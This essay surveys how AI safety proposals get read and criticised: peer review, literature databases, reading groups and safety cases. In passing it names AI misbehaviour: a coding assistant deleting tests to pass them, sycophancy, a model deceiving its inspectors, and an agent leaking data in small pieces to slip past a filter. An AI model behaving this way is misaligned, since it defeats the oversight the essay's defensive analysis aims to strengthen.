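# Shared reading and critique of AI safety proposals: how it is organised and what has worked

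## Safety proposals, critiques and what counts as success

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. AI alignment is one part of it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with more than 100 expert contributors, defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A capable system can still be misaligned. For example, a coding assistant asked to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests, which is not what the programmer wanted. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) counts organisational processes and governance standards as part of safety, and keeps "alignment" for the technical problem of ensuring that a highly capable system's objectives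 stay acceptable even in the worst case.

Researchers and companies keep proposing ways to solve these problems, but experiments can only partly show whether the proposals work. Claiming that a system is safe means claiming that something will not happen, and a run of good results does not establish that. Navaie argues that if a system passes 99.9% of its tests, the informative part is the 0.1% it failed. Testing a powerful system until it does something catastrophic would also be unethical. Evaluating a proposal therefore depends a good deal on other people reading it and looking for cases its author missed.

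### What a proposal looks like

A safety proposal is a method, plan or argument for making an AI system safe, and it must be specific enough to be shown wrong. "AI should respect human values" is too vague to qualify, because nothing a system did could show that the claim is wrong.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, qualifies as a safety proposal. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model further with those ratings as its reward, so it gives more of the kinds of answers people liked. This is meant to make the model behave as people intend. It could fail in a specific way. Raters reward what looks right to them, so a model might learn to flatter its users and agree with their mistakes, which researchers call sycophancy.

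A theoretical guarantee is a proof that a system will be safe if certain assumptions hold. For example, suppose a company puts *k* automatic monitors between an AI system and the outside world, and a harmful action gets out only if all of them miss it. If each monitor misses a harmful action with probability *p*, and the misses are independent, the chance that the action gets out is *p*^*k*. With *p* = 0.1 and *k* = 3, that is one in a thousand. The algebra is right, but the result depends on the independence assumption. If the company built all three monitors from the same underlying model, they may miss the same actions, and in the worst case the chance is one in ten, a hundred times the calculated figure.

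Most company plans are Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, documents in which a developer commits to particular safeguards once its systems reach a set level of dangerous ability. To give an invented example, a developer might commit that if a model can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, it will not release the model until outside testers have tried and failed to get that help. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

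### What a critique is

A critique is a written, reasoned claim that a proposal has a particular flaw or strength. For example, a reader might object that the three monitors share a model and work out how this affects the one-in-a-thousand figure.

For a real example, Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, takes on the company frameworks. They set triggers for weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and loss of control, and most have no trigger for a model that puts Black users at a disadvantage in, say, housing or employment. Silva notes two exceptions, from Nvidia and Cohere. Anyone can check the claim by opening the documents, which is a good part of its value. A company could reply that it left discrimination out on purpose because other rules and bodies deal with it; Bengio and colleagues limited their own report to risks at the frontier of AI capability partly on the ground that other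 assessments cover the broader concerns. People can disagree about whether that reply is good enough, but they would be disagreeing about a definite gap. "I don't trust company frameworks" would not have got them that far. (Whether the companies' safety teams ever see such a critique is another matter, since AI safety and AI ethics are largely separate literatures, as *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) documents.)

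A reader can ask whether a piece of research is worth doing and whether its details are right. One commenter on the forum post *Review AI Alignment posts* had the impression that academic reviewers generally answer both questions, while discussion on the alignment forums is largely about whether the work is worth doing. The distinction is useful because authors learn what to fix mostly from close review of the details.

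Peer review is the assessment of a work by other specialists, usually chosen by an editor, and it normally helps decide whether to publish the work. A critique needs no editor, and someone can write one years after a paper came out.

### Who writes and reads proposals, and where

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind write many of the proposals, and they have a level of access to their own best models that outsiders lack. Universities contribute through groups like the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and governments through institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Nonprofits include Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which tests the most advanced models. Independent researchers also contribute, some of them funded by grants.

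The same few people do much of the reading. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* portrays a field whose researchers, company staff and funders cluster in a few cities and often know one another socially. The pool of readers for any one problem is even smaller. The forum post *PSA* names the few groups its authors know of that work directly on aligning superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than people), though they say they are unsure where to draw the line.

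Companies also review their own researchers' work before publication, but not always to find flaws. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely read papers there, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how the paper would look. This is one anonymous source on one company, but it suggests that "the company reviewed it" could refer to a check for flaws or for appearances.

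The work appears in several places:

- arXiv is a free public archive of preprints, papers that their authors post before peer review or without it.
- Machine-learning conferences, of which NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are among the largest, send submissions to reviewers and publish the papers they accept.
- Companies post their frameworks, and a good deal of their research, on their own sites.
- LessWrong is a public forum of the rationalist community where many alignment researchers post findings and argue about them.
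- The Alignment Forum, which according to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* opened under that name in October 2018 as the successor to the Agent Foundations Forum, is for technical alignment research and admits only members who have earned the trust of existing ones.

None of these suits an author who wants hard criticism. A conference reviewer may know machine learning well but hardly know alignment. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, an older forum post, raised this worry and also complained that work which stays on arXiv or the Alignment Forum can struggle to get any deep feedback. *An Alignment Journal*, which announces a new journal for the field, adds that attention on preprint servers and forums can follow trends and hype.

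### Why critique is in short supply

Scientists surveyed in *Scientific sinkhole* reported spending about four hours on a first review and two more on a revised version, and a review cost about US$179 at their own salaries. *A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) estimates that reviewing for the world's journals took over 100 million hours in 2020. These figures cover science in general, and a safety proposal could easily take longer to review because the reader has to imagine failures that the author missed.

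Anyone can use a good critique once it is published, including the proposal's author, rival researchers and any company about to adopt the idea. The critic does all the work but gets only a small share of the benefit. Economists call this kind of thing a public good and expect people to supply too little of it, because each person does better if somebody else does the work. Sculley, Snoek and Wiltschko (2019), in *Avoiding a Tragedy of the Commons in the Peer Review Process*, warned that machine learning was heading for this problem as submissions grew, and suggested paying reviewers. *An Alignment Journal* describes the same problem in alignment, calling peer review a "crucial public good" with poor incentives for the people who provide it.

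Reviewing brings little reward. Transformer describes it in computer science as "obligatory, hard, and unpaid". Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewers at conferences, told the interviewers for *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (2026) that authors have every reason to argue at length over a paper, while reviewers have little reason to argue back. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) lists fear of retaliation among the pressures on reviewers. That fear must weigh more in a small field, where the author of a proposal may later help decide whether to hire the critic.

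Nobody is required to review preprints on bioRxiv and medRxiv, the archives for biology and medicine. Of all the preprints that appeared there in 2020, only about 7% received a public comment in roughly seven months, according to a study cited in *Publishing Without Journals* (2026). The comments were mostly criticisms, corrections and suggestions of the kind a referee would make. The figure overstates how much useful review is missing, because some readers will have written to authors privately and some preprints may not have deserved a comment, but the overstatement would have to be very large for the public-good argument to be wrong.

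Conferences get round the problem by requiring authors to review. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that ICML received 24,661 submissions in 2026 and had 17,886 reviewers. At three reviews per paper, that is about four reviews per reviewer, or about two working days at the pace given in *Scientific sinkhole*. But about a fifth of the papers submitted to ICLR in 2026 had no author who could serve as a reviewer, and *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) forecasts that the conference will pass 60,000 submissions for 2027.

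Safety papers are a growing part of this load. Silva found that they rose from 0.5% of accepted papers at ten conferences in 2020 (roughly 35 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (roughly 1,300). The totals are approximate because a language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, and the definition of safety included work on interpreting capable models, but the increase is hard to doubt.

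Paying people might help, but the evidence is mixed. *Paying for Publication with Peer Review* (2026) describes a field experiment in which cash made an economics journal's referees faster without reducing their motivation, and another experiment in which material rewards made reviews worse. Reviewers for five biomedical journals gave lack of time as their main reason for declining, which a modest fee does not solve.

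The shortage may already show in the safety literature. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. One person coded the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28%. The method also undercounts checks, because a paper cannot cite one carried out after it appeared. Nine of the ten papers discussed their own limitations in some substance, which suggests that authors are fairly willing to admit weaknesses and that the shortage is of other people looking for them.

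### Five levels of success

Because expert time is so scarce, it matters whether a review, contest or reading group achieves anything. Counts of participants and comments don't reliably show this. The scale below applies to all of these activities, and each level is harder to verify than the one above it.

| Level | What happened | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People read the proposal | Ask them, or count them |
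| 2 | They found flaws | Count the critiques |
| 3 | The flaws were real and new | A specialist checks each one against the proposal and against earlier criticism |
| 4 | The author answered or changed the proposal | Look for a reply, or compare versions |
| 5 | A decision about an AI system changed | Someone with inside knowledge explains what the developer or regulator would otherwise have done |

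The levels are not always reached in order, since a regulator might act on a critique that the author has not answered. The scale also underrates reviews of sound proposals. A careful search that finds no flaw is valuable if there is reason to think the searchers would have found one had it existed, but it only reaches level 1.

An event can look good and achieve nothing, as in this invented example. A company plans to guard a new coding agent with three monitors, as in the toy proof, and publishes the proposal with its one-in-a-thousand figure. A university group holds a Saturday event to criticise it. Forty people come, all of them read the main text, and by evening they have written 60 critiques. The organisers announce a success, which they could reasonably claim on levels 1 and 2.

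On Monday a specialist reviews the critiques. Thirty-three duplicate others, which leaves 27. Fifteen of those restate weaknesses from the company's own limitations section. Nine dispute claims the company never made, for instance that the monitors would stop a thief from copying the model. The remaining three are correct, but a researcher had posted all three on LessWrong in the spring, and the company had replied to them then. None of the critiques identifies a flaw that is both real and new. The company skims the organisers' summary, finds nothing in it to answer, leaves the proposal unchanged and starts selling the agent on the planned date.

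According to an appendix that nobody opened on Saturday, the three monitors are all versions of one model. A reader who got to that page and wrote two paragraphs about it would have reached level 3 alone.

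## Gathering the literature and reading it together

At the hypothetical Saturday event, three correct critiques achieved nothing because a researcher had posted the same points months earlier. Their writers could not easily have known this, since the literature is scattered and companies keep some of their work private. A critic who wants to say something new needs a list of existing work and, ideally, a few other people who have read the same things.

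### Collecting the works

*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, released by Riedel and Deibel in December 2020, lists research on the safety of transformative AI, roughly meaning AI that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Riedel and Deibel chose 17 organisations that worked at least partly on the problem, looked for everything each had written since 2016, and asked the organisations what was missing. Almost all replied. The pair collected about 360 papers, reports and books this way, and thought that set was close to complete. They added about 570 other items without trying to be thorough.

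For *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, the bibliographic details took almost no time, since free software turns a paper's identifier into a full entry with one click. Corresponding with people and deciding how to classify each paper took longer. The compilers' most important rule was to leave out any paper that would probably have been written even if nobody had worried about transformative AI. This rule soon proved awkward. When a reader of the EA Forum copy pointed out missing papers by Hendrycks and others, the compilers added them, but guessed that they would drop them at the next year's review for being too concerned with the near term.

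One of the database's main purposes was to show donors what safety organisations have achieved, and a motive rule makes sense for that. It works poorly for critics, because someone checking the three-monitor plan wants every paper on why monitors miss the same things, whatever its authors' motive.

Coverage was also weakest for web writing, which is probably where a critic would look first. Riedel and Deibel described their selection of it as "pretty random". It came to 358 items, including 161 posts on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong or the EA Forum. For papers, citation counts gave them a rough idea of what people were discussing. They had no equally easy way to pick out notable forum posts, which collect no citations on Google Scholar.

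They also found fewer recent technical papers from their chosen organisations, with 73 from 2019 and 50 from 2020. They suggested several causes, including the pandemic, but found none of them convincing. Some of the drop could be due to delay, because an organisation can list a paper only after its authors report it, and a review article can't mention papers that came out after it. Any hand-made bibliography will have this problem, which matters more for critics than for historians.

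Jan Kirchner and four colleagues automated more of the work in 2022. They collected alignment research from various places where people publish it and trained a classifier to sort texts into relevant and irrelevant. The classifier found relevant articles they had not originally included. Volunteers at StampyAI, a project that answers the public's questions about AI safety, now maintain the program that gathers the texts. In their documentation, they warn anyone training a language model on the collection that much of it is about doom.

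### Sorting them

Riedel and Deibel sorted papers into two categories, "technical safety" and "meta safety", with forecasting, governance and strategy in the second. That was enough for counting papers, but it doesn't help much if you are looking for objections to a particular method.

Kirchner's group found five clusters in the data, and *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) uses them as a map of the field. They are agents that act in some environment, theoretical foundations, tools such as language models, governance, and human values. Because the clusters overlap, adversarial training, which means training a system on inputs chosen to make it fail, appears under both agents and tools, and its critics have to search both.

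Arb Research, a small research group, takes a different approach in its yearly survey. The first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023), criticised the field's lack of common knowledge about which ideas people had abandoned or merely renamed. The latest, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, sorts work by "research agenda", a loose unit that can cover several papers and organisations with similar methods or aims. It lists about 75 agendas, and one piece of work can appear under several. It also has a "graveyard" for agendas known to be inactive, which is useful to anyone thinking of proposing one again.

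The website entry on weak-to-strong generalisation in *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* shows why agendas are good material for critique. Weak-to-strong generalisation is the idea of using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The entry gives its theory of change in three steps: find techniques that supervise superior models better than human feedback does, track whether they fail as capabilities increase, and keep stronger systems aligned by amplifying the weak supervision. A critic can challenge any of these steps. For instance, a technique might work on every model tested so far and then fail on the first model able to notice the supervision. The entry also lists the target as the average case, so someone who objects that the method would fail against the worst conceivable model is disputing a claim that isn't part of the agenda.

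*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sorts research by its aim. Its chapter on building trustworthy systems separates defining the system's purpose, building the system, and verifying that it works as specified. It is useful to ask about each of these when reading a single proposal. The three-monitor plan, for example, fails at verification because nobody checked that the monitors were independent.

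### Summarising them

Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, sent the first issue of his Alignment Newsletter in April 2018 to himself and one test recipient. Most weeks he and a few helpers summarised new research and added opinions on it. A year after the first issue, *Alignment newsletter one year retrospective* (Shah, 2019) reported 889 subscribers.

*Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* distinguishes two kinds of summary. An "advertisement" gives the problem and the result so that readers can decide whether to open the paper. An "explanation" also gives the key insights behind the result, so that readers can learn them without opening it. The newsletter had moved towards explanations over time. Critics need explanations, because a problem and a result don't give them much to object to. But even a good explanation will probably leave out details such as the sentence in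 the appendix about which model the monitors share, so a summary is mainly useful for choosing what to read in full.

To catch mistakes with little effort, Shah also posted a planned summary as a comment under the original work, where the authors could correct it. When he did this under Riedel and Deibel's announcement, the reply was "Looks fine, thanks."

The shallow reviews show what can happen when an entry misses that step. The 2025 team started with more than 2,000 links and kept about 700. They spent about two hours on each entry, up from about one hour in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*. At roughly 80 entries, counting the ones on companies, that is 160 hours, or a month of full-time work. They said openly that they weren't specialists in almost any of it, and more than thirty people who know the field gave feedback or other help. Still, a commenter from AE Studio reported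 that the entry on the company's own agenda gave made-up titles for three of its papers or posts. It also listed a critique that didn't seem to exist, with a web address that was obviously a placeholder. The commenter blamed a language model. (The team had said elsewhere that they wrote the review themselves and had noted the specific ways they used language models.)

One bad entry among 80 doesn't discredit a review whose authors ask for corrections, but an invented critique is an especially unhelpful error because a reader may conclude that somebody has already made the objection and move on.

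Length can also mislead. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* drew an objection from a commenter who said it shouldn't be done at all, because such a long list fools people into thinking there has been a lot of progress. The team disagreed. The commenter had a point about how people skim, but that's a reason to mark which agendas have results and which have only plans, and critics would want that anyway.

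The *International AI Safety Report* is a much larger operation. The advisory panel to Bengio and colleagues includes representatives nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its members gave technical feedback only, and neither they nor the report endorse any particular policy. That restriction probably makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to take part in the same review of evidence. The report is a good place to find out what researchers know about a risk. It isn't a catalogue of proposals with objections attached, so it wouldn't have helped anyone at the Saturday event find out whether their critique was new. (AI-Plans, a website that has also run critique contests, does list plans alongside criticisms of them.)

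### Keeping the list alive

Larks, a pseudonymous writer on the EA Forum, reviewed each year's safety research by organisation and compared what each group had produced with its budget. The reviews were thorough and popular, but the last one covered 2021. Larks later explained that writing them had become a huge amount of somewhat painful work, and that it was never clear how many people they helped. The reviews got many upvotes, but so did posts that took far less effort. Another user then offered to pay for reports on the missing years.

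That offer would have been more useful earlier, but people who use a free review rarely tell its author.

| Project | Years | Who did the work | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larks's reviews | 2016–2021 | One writer | Stopped |
| Alignment Newsletter | 2018 to at least July 2022 | One editor, with up to nine helpers | No later issue in its podcast listing |
| Riedel and Deibel's database | 2020 | Two people | A reader later asked whether updates were "on the backburner" |
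| Kirchner's dataset | 2022 onwards | Five authors, then volunteers | Survives as open-source software |
| Shallow reviews | 2023–2025 | A small team with a grant | Third edition out; a continuously updated version under discussion |
| International AI Safety Report | 2025 onwards | More than 100 experts | Second edition out in February 2026 |

The newsletter gained readers more easily than it kept contributors. It had 2,443 subscribers after three years and, according to the EA Forum's entry on the *Alignment Newsletter*, more than 2,600 by March 2022. The share of subscribers who opened an issue fell from just over half to 39%, but the number who did roughly doubled, from about 450 to about 950. Of the nine people who could in theory contribute, over half had stopped writing summaries by the third year, and the rest wrote only occasionally. Shah considered the scheme a success because most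 of the new recruits had written a fair number of good summaries before they stopped or cut back, but to continue it he would have had to keep finding new contributors.

He chose to cover less instead, understandably, since reading everything is dull once you have worked out what you think is important. As his views settled, he picked articles partly by how well they fitted those views, and he warned readers that other researchers would pick quite a different set. The newsletter was therefore becoming less useful as an overview well before issue 173, the last one shown on the directory page for the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*.

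Six projects are too few to prove much, but the ones still going are supported by a grant, a government or a computer program. Riedel and Deibel thought maintaining their database for a year would be an excellent side project for a graduate student. It might be, but someone else would have to take over when the student graduated.

Language models have made it much easier to collect papers. *The Guardrail* is a free website that pulls new papers from arXiv every day, uses a language model to sort them, and emails a weekly top ten. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* presents a database built the same way, and forum posts are now being added to it, starting from Kirchner's dataset. One reader of that database complained that "adversarial robustness" was too broad a category because it covered several quite different kinds of attack, so a person still has to decide which distinctions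 matter.

### How divided the literature is

Even with a complete list of papers, critics would still read mostly work from their own side. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller tried to measure this for AI safety and AI ethics. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from all of the about 102,000 published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then labelled each author by the keywords in that author's papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-author links joined people on the same side.

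That number overstates the split, because the labelling itself produces some of it. Two people who write a safety paper together both get safety keywords from it, so co-authors tend to have matching labels even if neither cares which side the other is on. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks with randomly shuffled labels, but that doesn't fix the problem, because shuffling also breaks the connection between co-authors' labels. Also, 51% of authors with two or more papers had used both kinds of keyword.

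Another of their measures is probably less vulnerable, because it mostly concerns people who have never written together. It is the share of pairs, each made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, who are linked by a chain of at most five co-authorships. That share is 16.9%, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random, which is a real gap but not a huge one.

Their most striking claim is that a few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, but the figure is still 52.9% when the labels are shuffled. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the general shape of co-author networks, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else, and it would exist even if safety and ethics researchers got on perfectly.

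Co-authorship is also an indirect measure of shared reading and critique, because people can read and criticise strangers' work, and often do it better. A citation study would show more directly who reads whom, but Roytburg and Miller decided against one because they consider citations a noisy sign of influence. They also left out preprints and forum posts. Much of the argument about alignment happens on forums, so their study can't show how far academics ignore it. Forum readers can also miss academic work. The 2024 shallow review included a special search of conferences and arXiv for work that never appears on the alignment forums, and found academic work hard to discover.

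Different words for the same idea make all this worse. *Mind the Gap* gives the example of trying to see inside a model, which safety researchers call interpretability and ethics researchers call transparency. Even within safety, "reward hacking", "specification gaming" and "Goodhart's law" all describe systems that satisfy a measure of success without doing what people wanted.

The plan to use three monitors assumes that they will fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the same assumption about separately written programs. They had 27 programs written to one specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed together far more often than independence would predict. This is a strong precedent for a critic of the monitor plan, but a search for "AI monitoring" is unlikely to find it. The useful search terms are "multiversion programming" and, in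 reliability engineering, "common-cause failure".

Some search tools that are supposed to find related papers can inherit the same division. SPECTER, which Arman Cohan and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a well-known example. It turns a paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, which one can picture as a position on a map, and treats nearby papers as related. To train it, the researchers used groups of three papers: a paper *P*, a paper *P*⁺ that *P* cites, and a paper *P*⁻ that *P* doesn't cite. Training reduces the quantity

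max( *d*(*P*, *P*⁺) − *d*(*P*, *P*⁻) + *m*, 0 ),

where *d* is the distance between two papers and *m* is a fixed margin. The quantity is zero only when the cited paper is closer than the uncited one by at least *m*. Suppose *m* is 1, the cited paper is at distance 2 and the uncited paper is at distance 2.5. The result is 0.5, so training pulls the cited paper closer and pushes the uncited one away.

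If two communities work on the same problem but never cite each other, a paper from one can never be *P*⁺ for a paper from the other, so training never directly pulls the two together. It can push them apart, though, because a paper from one can still be *P*⁻ for a paper from the other. Similar abstracts will still land near each other, because the tool starts from a language model that already captures something about what words mean. But communities that don't cite each other often don't share vocabulary either, and then neither citations nor wording will show that their papers are related.

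A critic can get around some of this by describing the failure in plain words ("several checks all miss the same thing") and searching for that in other fields. Asking somebody who works in one of those fields is often quicker.

### Reading groups and courses

People may find the right paper and still not read it carefully. A reading group gives them a deadline for doing so and someone to disagree with.

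Katja Grace started a reading group on LessWrong in September 2014 for Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which had come out that summer. Each week for 29 weeks, she posted a summary of the next part of the book, with notes, questions and suggestions for further research, and people replied in the comments. Because the discussion was written, anyone with an objection to the book can still check whether a reader raised it at the time.

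The AISafety.com reading group, which Søren Elverlin runs, meets online and usually covers a different article or paper each time. A presenter summarises the text, the group discusses it, and recordings of the presentations go on YouTube. Newcomers can use the recordings to catch up, but a good objection from the discussion may be lost unless somebody writes it down.

The nonprofit BlueDot Impact runs an alignment course that grew out of AGI Safety Fundamentals, for which the researcher Richard Ngo wrote the original curriculum. Participants read set texts each week and discuss them in a small group with a facilitator. Courses like this teach many people the same vocabulary and basic arguments, which makes later criticism easier to write and understand.

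None of this shows that participants become better critics. Attendance is level 1 on the scale of success. A course can usually also report who finished and who later found a job in the field, but people who apply for an alignment course would probably have read about alignment anyway. Measuring what the course added would require comparing participants with similar people who didn't take it, ideally by assigning places at random. Nobody seems to have published such a trial for AI safety.

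### What medicine found when it ran the trials

Doctors have held journal clubs, meetings to discuss a recent paper, for more than a century, and a few researchers have tested them properly. Mark Linzer and colleagues (1988) randomly assigned 44 hospital interns to a journal club or a series of ordinary seminars. The journal club taught epidemiology and statistics through discussion of papers, and each intern attended about five sessions on average. The journal club interns learned more about the subject and reported better reading habits, but they did not get better at finding the strengths and weaknesses of a test article.

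Rod Taylor and colleagues (2004) tried a half-day workshop on critical appraisal with 145 health professionals in England and tested them six months later. Those who had taken the workshop scored 2.6 points higher on a knowledge test than those still waiting for it (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 4.6). They were also slightly better at appraising the results of a review article (1.2 points, with an interval that only just excluded zero), but showed no clear improvement in the other parts of appraisal.

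Helen MacRae and colleagues (2004) got better results with practising surgeons in Canada. Their online journal club included clinical papers, articles on research methods, email discussions, and written critiques of the papers' clinical and methodological quality. Surgeons in the club did better on a test of appraisal skill than a control group that got only the clinical papers.

A 2011 Cochrane review by Tanya Horsley and colleagues found only these three trials worth including, with 272 participants in total, and none had measured whether patients got better care. This limited evidence suggests that people reliably gain knowledge from these programmes but improve less reliably at finding flaws in an unfamiliar paper. The one programme that clearly improved this skill included written model critiques, which may be why it worked, but the surgeons also differed from the interns in age and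 experience and took a different test.

Drug trials should be easier to appraise than AI safety proposals, because readers can check for familiar problems, such as whether the doctors knew which patients got the drug or whether many patients dropped out. A safety proposal might fail in a way nobody has written down. If five sessions weren't enough to make interns better at appraising trials, an alignment group shouldn't assume that a term of discussion will make its members better at appraising safety proposals.

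A large course could test whether it improves people's criticism at moderate cost. It could randomly assign applicants to start now or later, ask everyone to criticise the same proposal, and have specialists mark the answers without knowing who had taken the course. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of *d* standard deviations at the standard 5% significance level, each group needs about 15.7/*d*² people. That is 44 people per group for an improvement of 0.6, and 175 for an improvement of 0.3, which seems more realistic given the medical results. A weekly reading group couldn't recruit that many people, but a popular course might over several intakes.

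### Choices for an organiser

Until someone runs that trial, organisers have to choose formats on weaker evidence.

A fixed curriculum is better for beginners. The organiser can prepare it once, facilitators learn where people get stuck, and everyone ends up knowing the standard objections. It is less useful for producing critiques, because by the tenth intake a participant's objection to a set text is very unlikely to be new, and the text's author has probably moved on. Groups that want to affect a proposal should read recent ones, while the author is still revising, though they will waste some sessions on papers that turn out not to matter. A sensible compromise is to run the curriculum first and then have its graduates read new work, with one member assigned to search for earlier criticism before each meeting.

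Talking is more fun than writing, and more people will come if there's no homework, but a spoken objection reaches only the people in the room, most of whom can't act on it. The surgeons' trial also gives some reason to think that written critiques help people learn. A note with a page reference, the claim at issue and two sentences on how it fails would be enough for a specialist to check. People should write their notes before the discussion starts, because once a confident member has said what's wrong with a paper, the others tend to look for problems in the same place.

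The hardest choice is whether to invite the author. An author can quickly clear up misunderstandings, and would have corrected the nine critiques that attacked claims the company never made. But authors are persuasive about their own work. When Shah was unimpressed by a paper, his opinion of it almost always rose after he talked to the authors. He took this as a sign that he had often misjudged the work, and he was in a good position to know. The change may also be partly because people are kinder to someone they have just had a pleasant conversation with, and his experience can't separate the two explanations. Junior members may also hold back criticism in front of the author for fear of retaliation.

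A group can get most of the benefit by first meeting without the author, agreeing on written objections, and sending them with an invitation to the next session. The author arrives prepared, and the group has a record of what it thought before hearing the defence. If the group drops an objection during the conversation, members can reread their notes and consider whether the author answered it.

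## Writing a proposal so that its flaws can be found

How many flaws a reading group finds also depends on how the author wrote the proposal. If the company had written only that it would "monitor its agents closely", outside readers could not have discovered that its three monitors shared a model. A proposal that readers can check states its claim, the system and threat it covers, the assumptions behind it, the result that would count as failure, and the evidence for each step. An author can have all of these in mind but write down only the claim.

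### Rewriting a vague proposal

Suppose a company announces, "our coding agents will always operate under meaningful human oversight". If a critic objects that staff are too busy to watch every action, the company can answer that meaningful oversight never meant watching every action. The same plan can be written so that readers can check it.

| Part | The rewritten plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | The company will stop at least 99% of the agent's attempts to send confidential data outside its network |
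| System and threat | One coding agent, which only the company's own staff use. The threat is the agent sending data out on its own initiative; dishonest employees are out of scope |
| Assumptions | An automatic filter flags the attempts, an employee reads each flagged action and blocks the harmful ones, and the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real work |
| What would count as failure | More than 1% of attempts succeed in a test, or anyone finds a real leak |
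| Evidence | The filter flagged 192 of 200 planted attempts. Employees blocked 97 of 100 flagged attempts, taking ten minutes over each. In normal use the filter flags 600 actions a day, and two employees review them |

The plan's own numbers now contradict its claim. The filter catches 96% of attempts and the employees block 97% of those, so together they stop 0.96 × 0.97, or about 93%. Roughly 7% get through, which is about seven times the limit in the claim.

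The 97% is also too high. Two people working eight hours have 960 minutes in total for 600 actions, or 96 seconds per action, but reviewers in the test had ten minutes per action.

Even a perfect score on the filter test wouldn't have been enough to rule out a miss rate of 1%. If a filter misses a share *p* of attempts, its chance of catching all *n* planted ones is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A filter that misses 1% of attempts would therefore have a 13% chance of catching all 200 planted attempts. The company would need to plant at least 299 to bring that chance below 5%.

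Other flaws take some knowledge of the subject to spot. If employees wrote the planted attempts, they probably had the agent send whole files, whereas a real agent might send a file in fifty harmless-looking pieces. A critic could also question the proposal's scope. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers first draw a boundary around the system. If they draw it too tightly, some of the risks they are responsible for go unaddressed, and if they draw it too widely, they have to answer for things they can't control. Here the company left out dishonest employees, who could tell the agent to send the data. Another team may handle that risk, and the reader can now ask which one.

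The company is at a disadvantage because it has given its critics an embarrassing figure, which a competitor that promised "meaningful oversight" has not done. Reviewers can reduce this disadvantage by treating a missing part of a proposal as a flaw in itself.

### Eleven proposals and four questions

A common form also makes proposals easier to compare. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, put the same four questions to every proposal on his list:

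- Outer alignment: if a model really pursued the objective it was trained on, would we like the result?
- Inner alignment: will training produce a model that pursues that objective, and not some other goal that happened to score well?
- Training competitiveness: could a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals afford to train this way without losing the lead?
- Performance competitiveness: could the finished system do the work people want advanced AI to do?

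The last two questions rule out doing nothing, which is safe in itself but leaves everyone else's AI as dangerous as before.

His first proposal is to train agents in a simulated world that rewards honesty and cooperation, and then have people inspect them with transparency tools, which partly show what goes on inside a model. On outer alignment, Hubinger worried that the agents might learn to cooperate with each other but not with us. On inner alignment, he thought inspection could plausibly catch a model that had learned the wrong goal, but probably not one that was actively trying to fool the inspectors. Training could be expensive if the simulated world had to be very complex, and the agents would be useful only for the skills that world rewarded.

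In the second proposal, imitative amplification, a person answers questions with a model's help, the developer trains the model to imitate the answers that the two produce together, and the process repeats. In the limit, the model imitates an enormous tree of people consulting each other. Outer alignment then depends on whether we would trust such a tree, and performance depends on whether it could solve problems that take sudden insight. As in the first proposal, inner alignment depends on whether an overseer can catch a deceptive model.

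The two proposals have little else in common, so readers who studied them separately, as most earlier work had done, could easily miss that they share a weak point. That work had also concentrated on outer alignment, so many proposals had no published answer to the inner alignment question.

Even without the verdicts, the list of proposals shows which techniques they share. Five of the eleven include relaxed adversarial training, in which an overseer estimates how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe and the developer trains the model to lower that estimate. Three others include transparency tools. A critic who found a general flaw in relaxed adversarial training would therefore have found a flaw in five of the proposals.

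Hubinger warned that he was describing his own version of each proposal, which its creators might not endorse, so a critic who refutes his version still has to check theirs. His answers are also judgements, most of them not backed by experiments, which was hard to avoid because nobody could build the systems in 2020. The questions suit proposals for training a trustworthy model, but they don't fit the three-monitor plan very well, because it is meant to limit the damage from a model that may not be trustworthy.

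### How a safety case works

A safety case requires more than answers to four questions. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The aviation and nuclear industries already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

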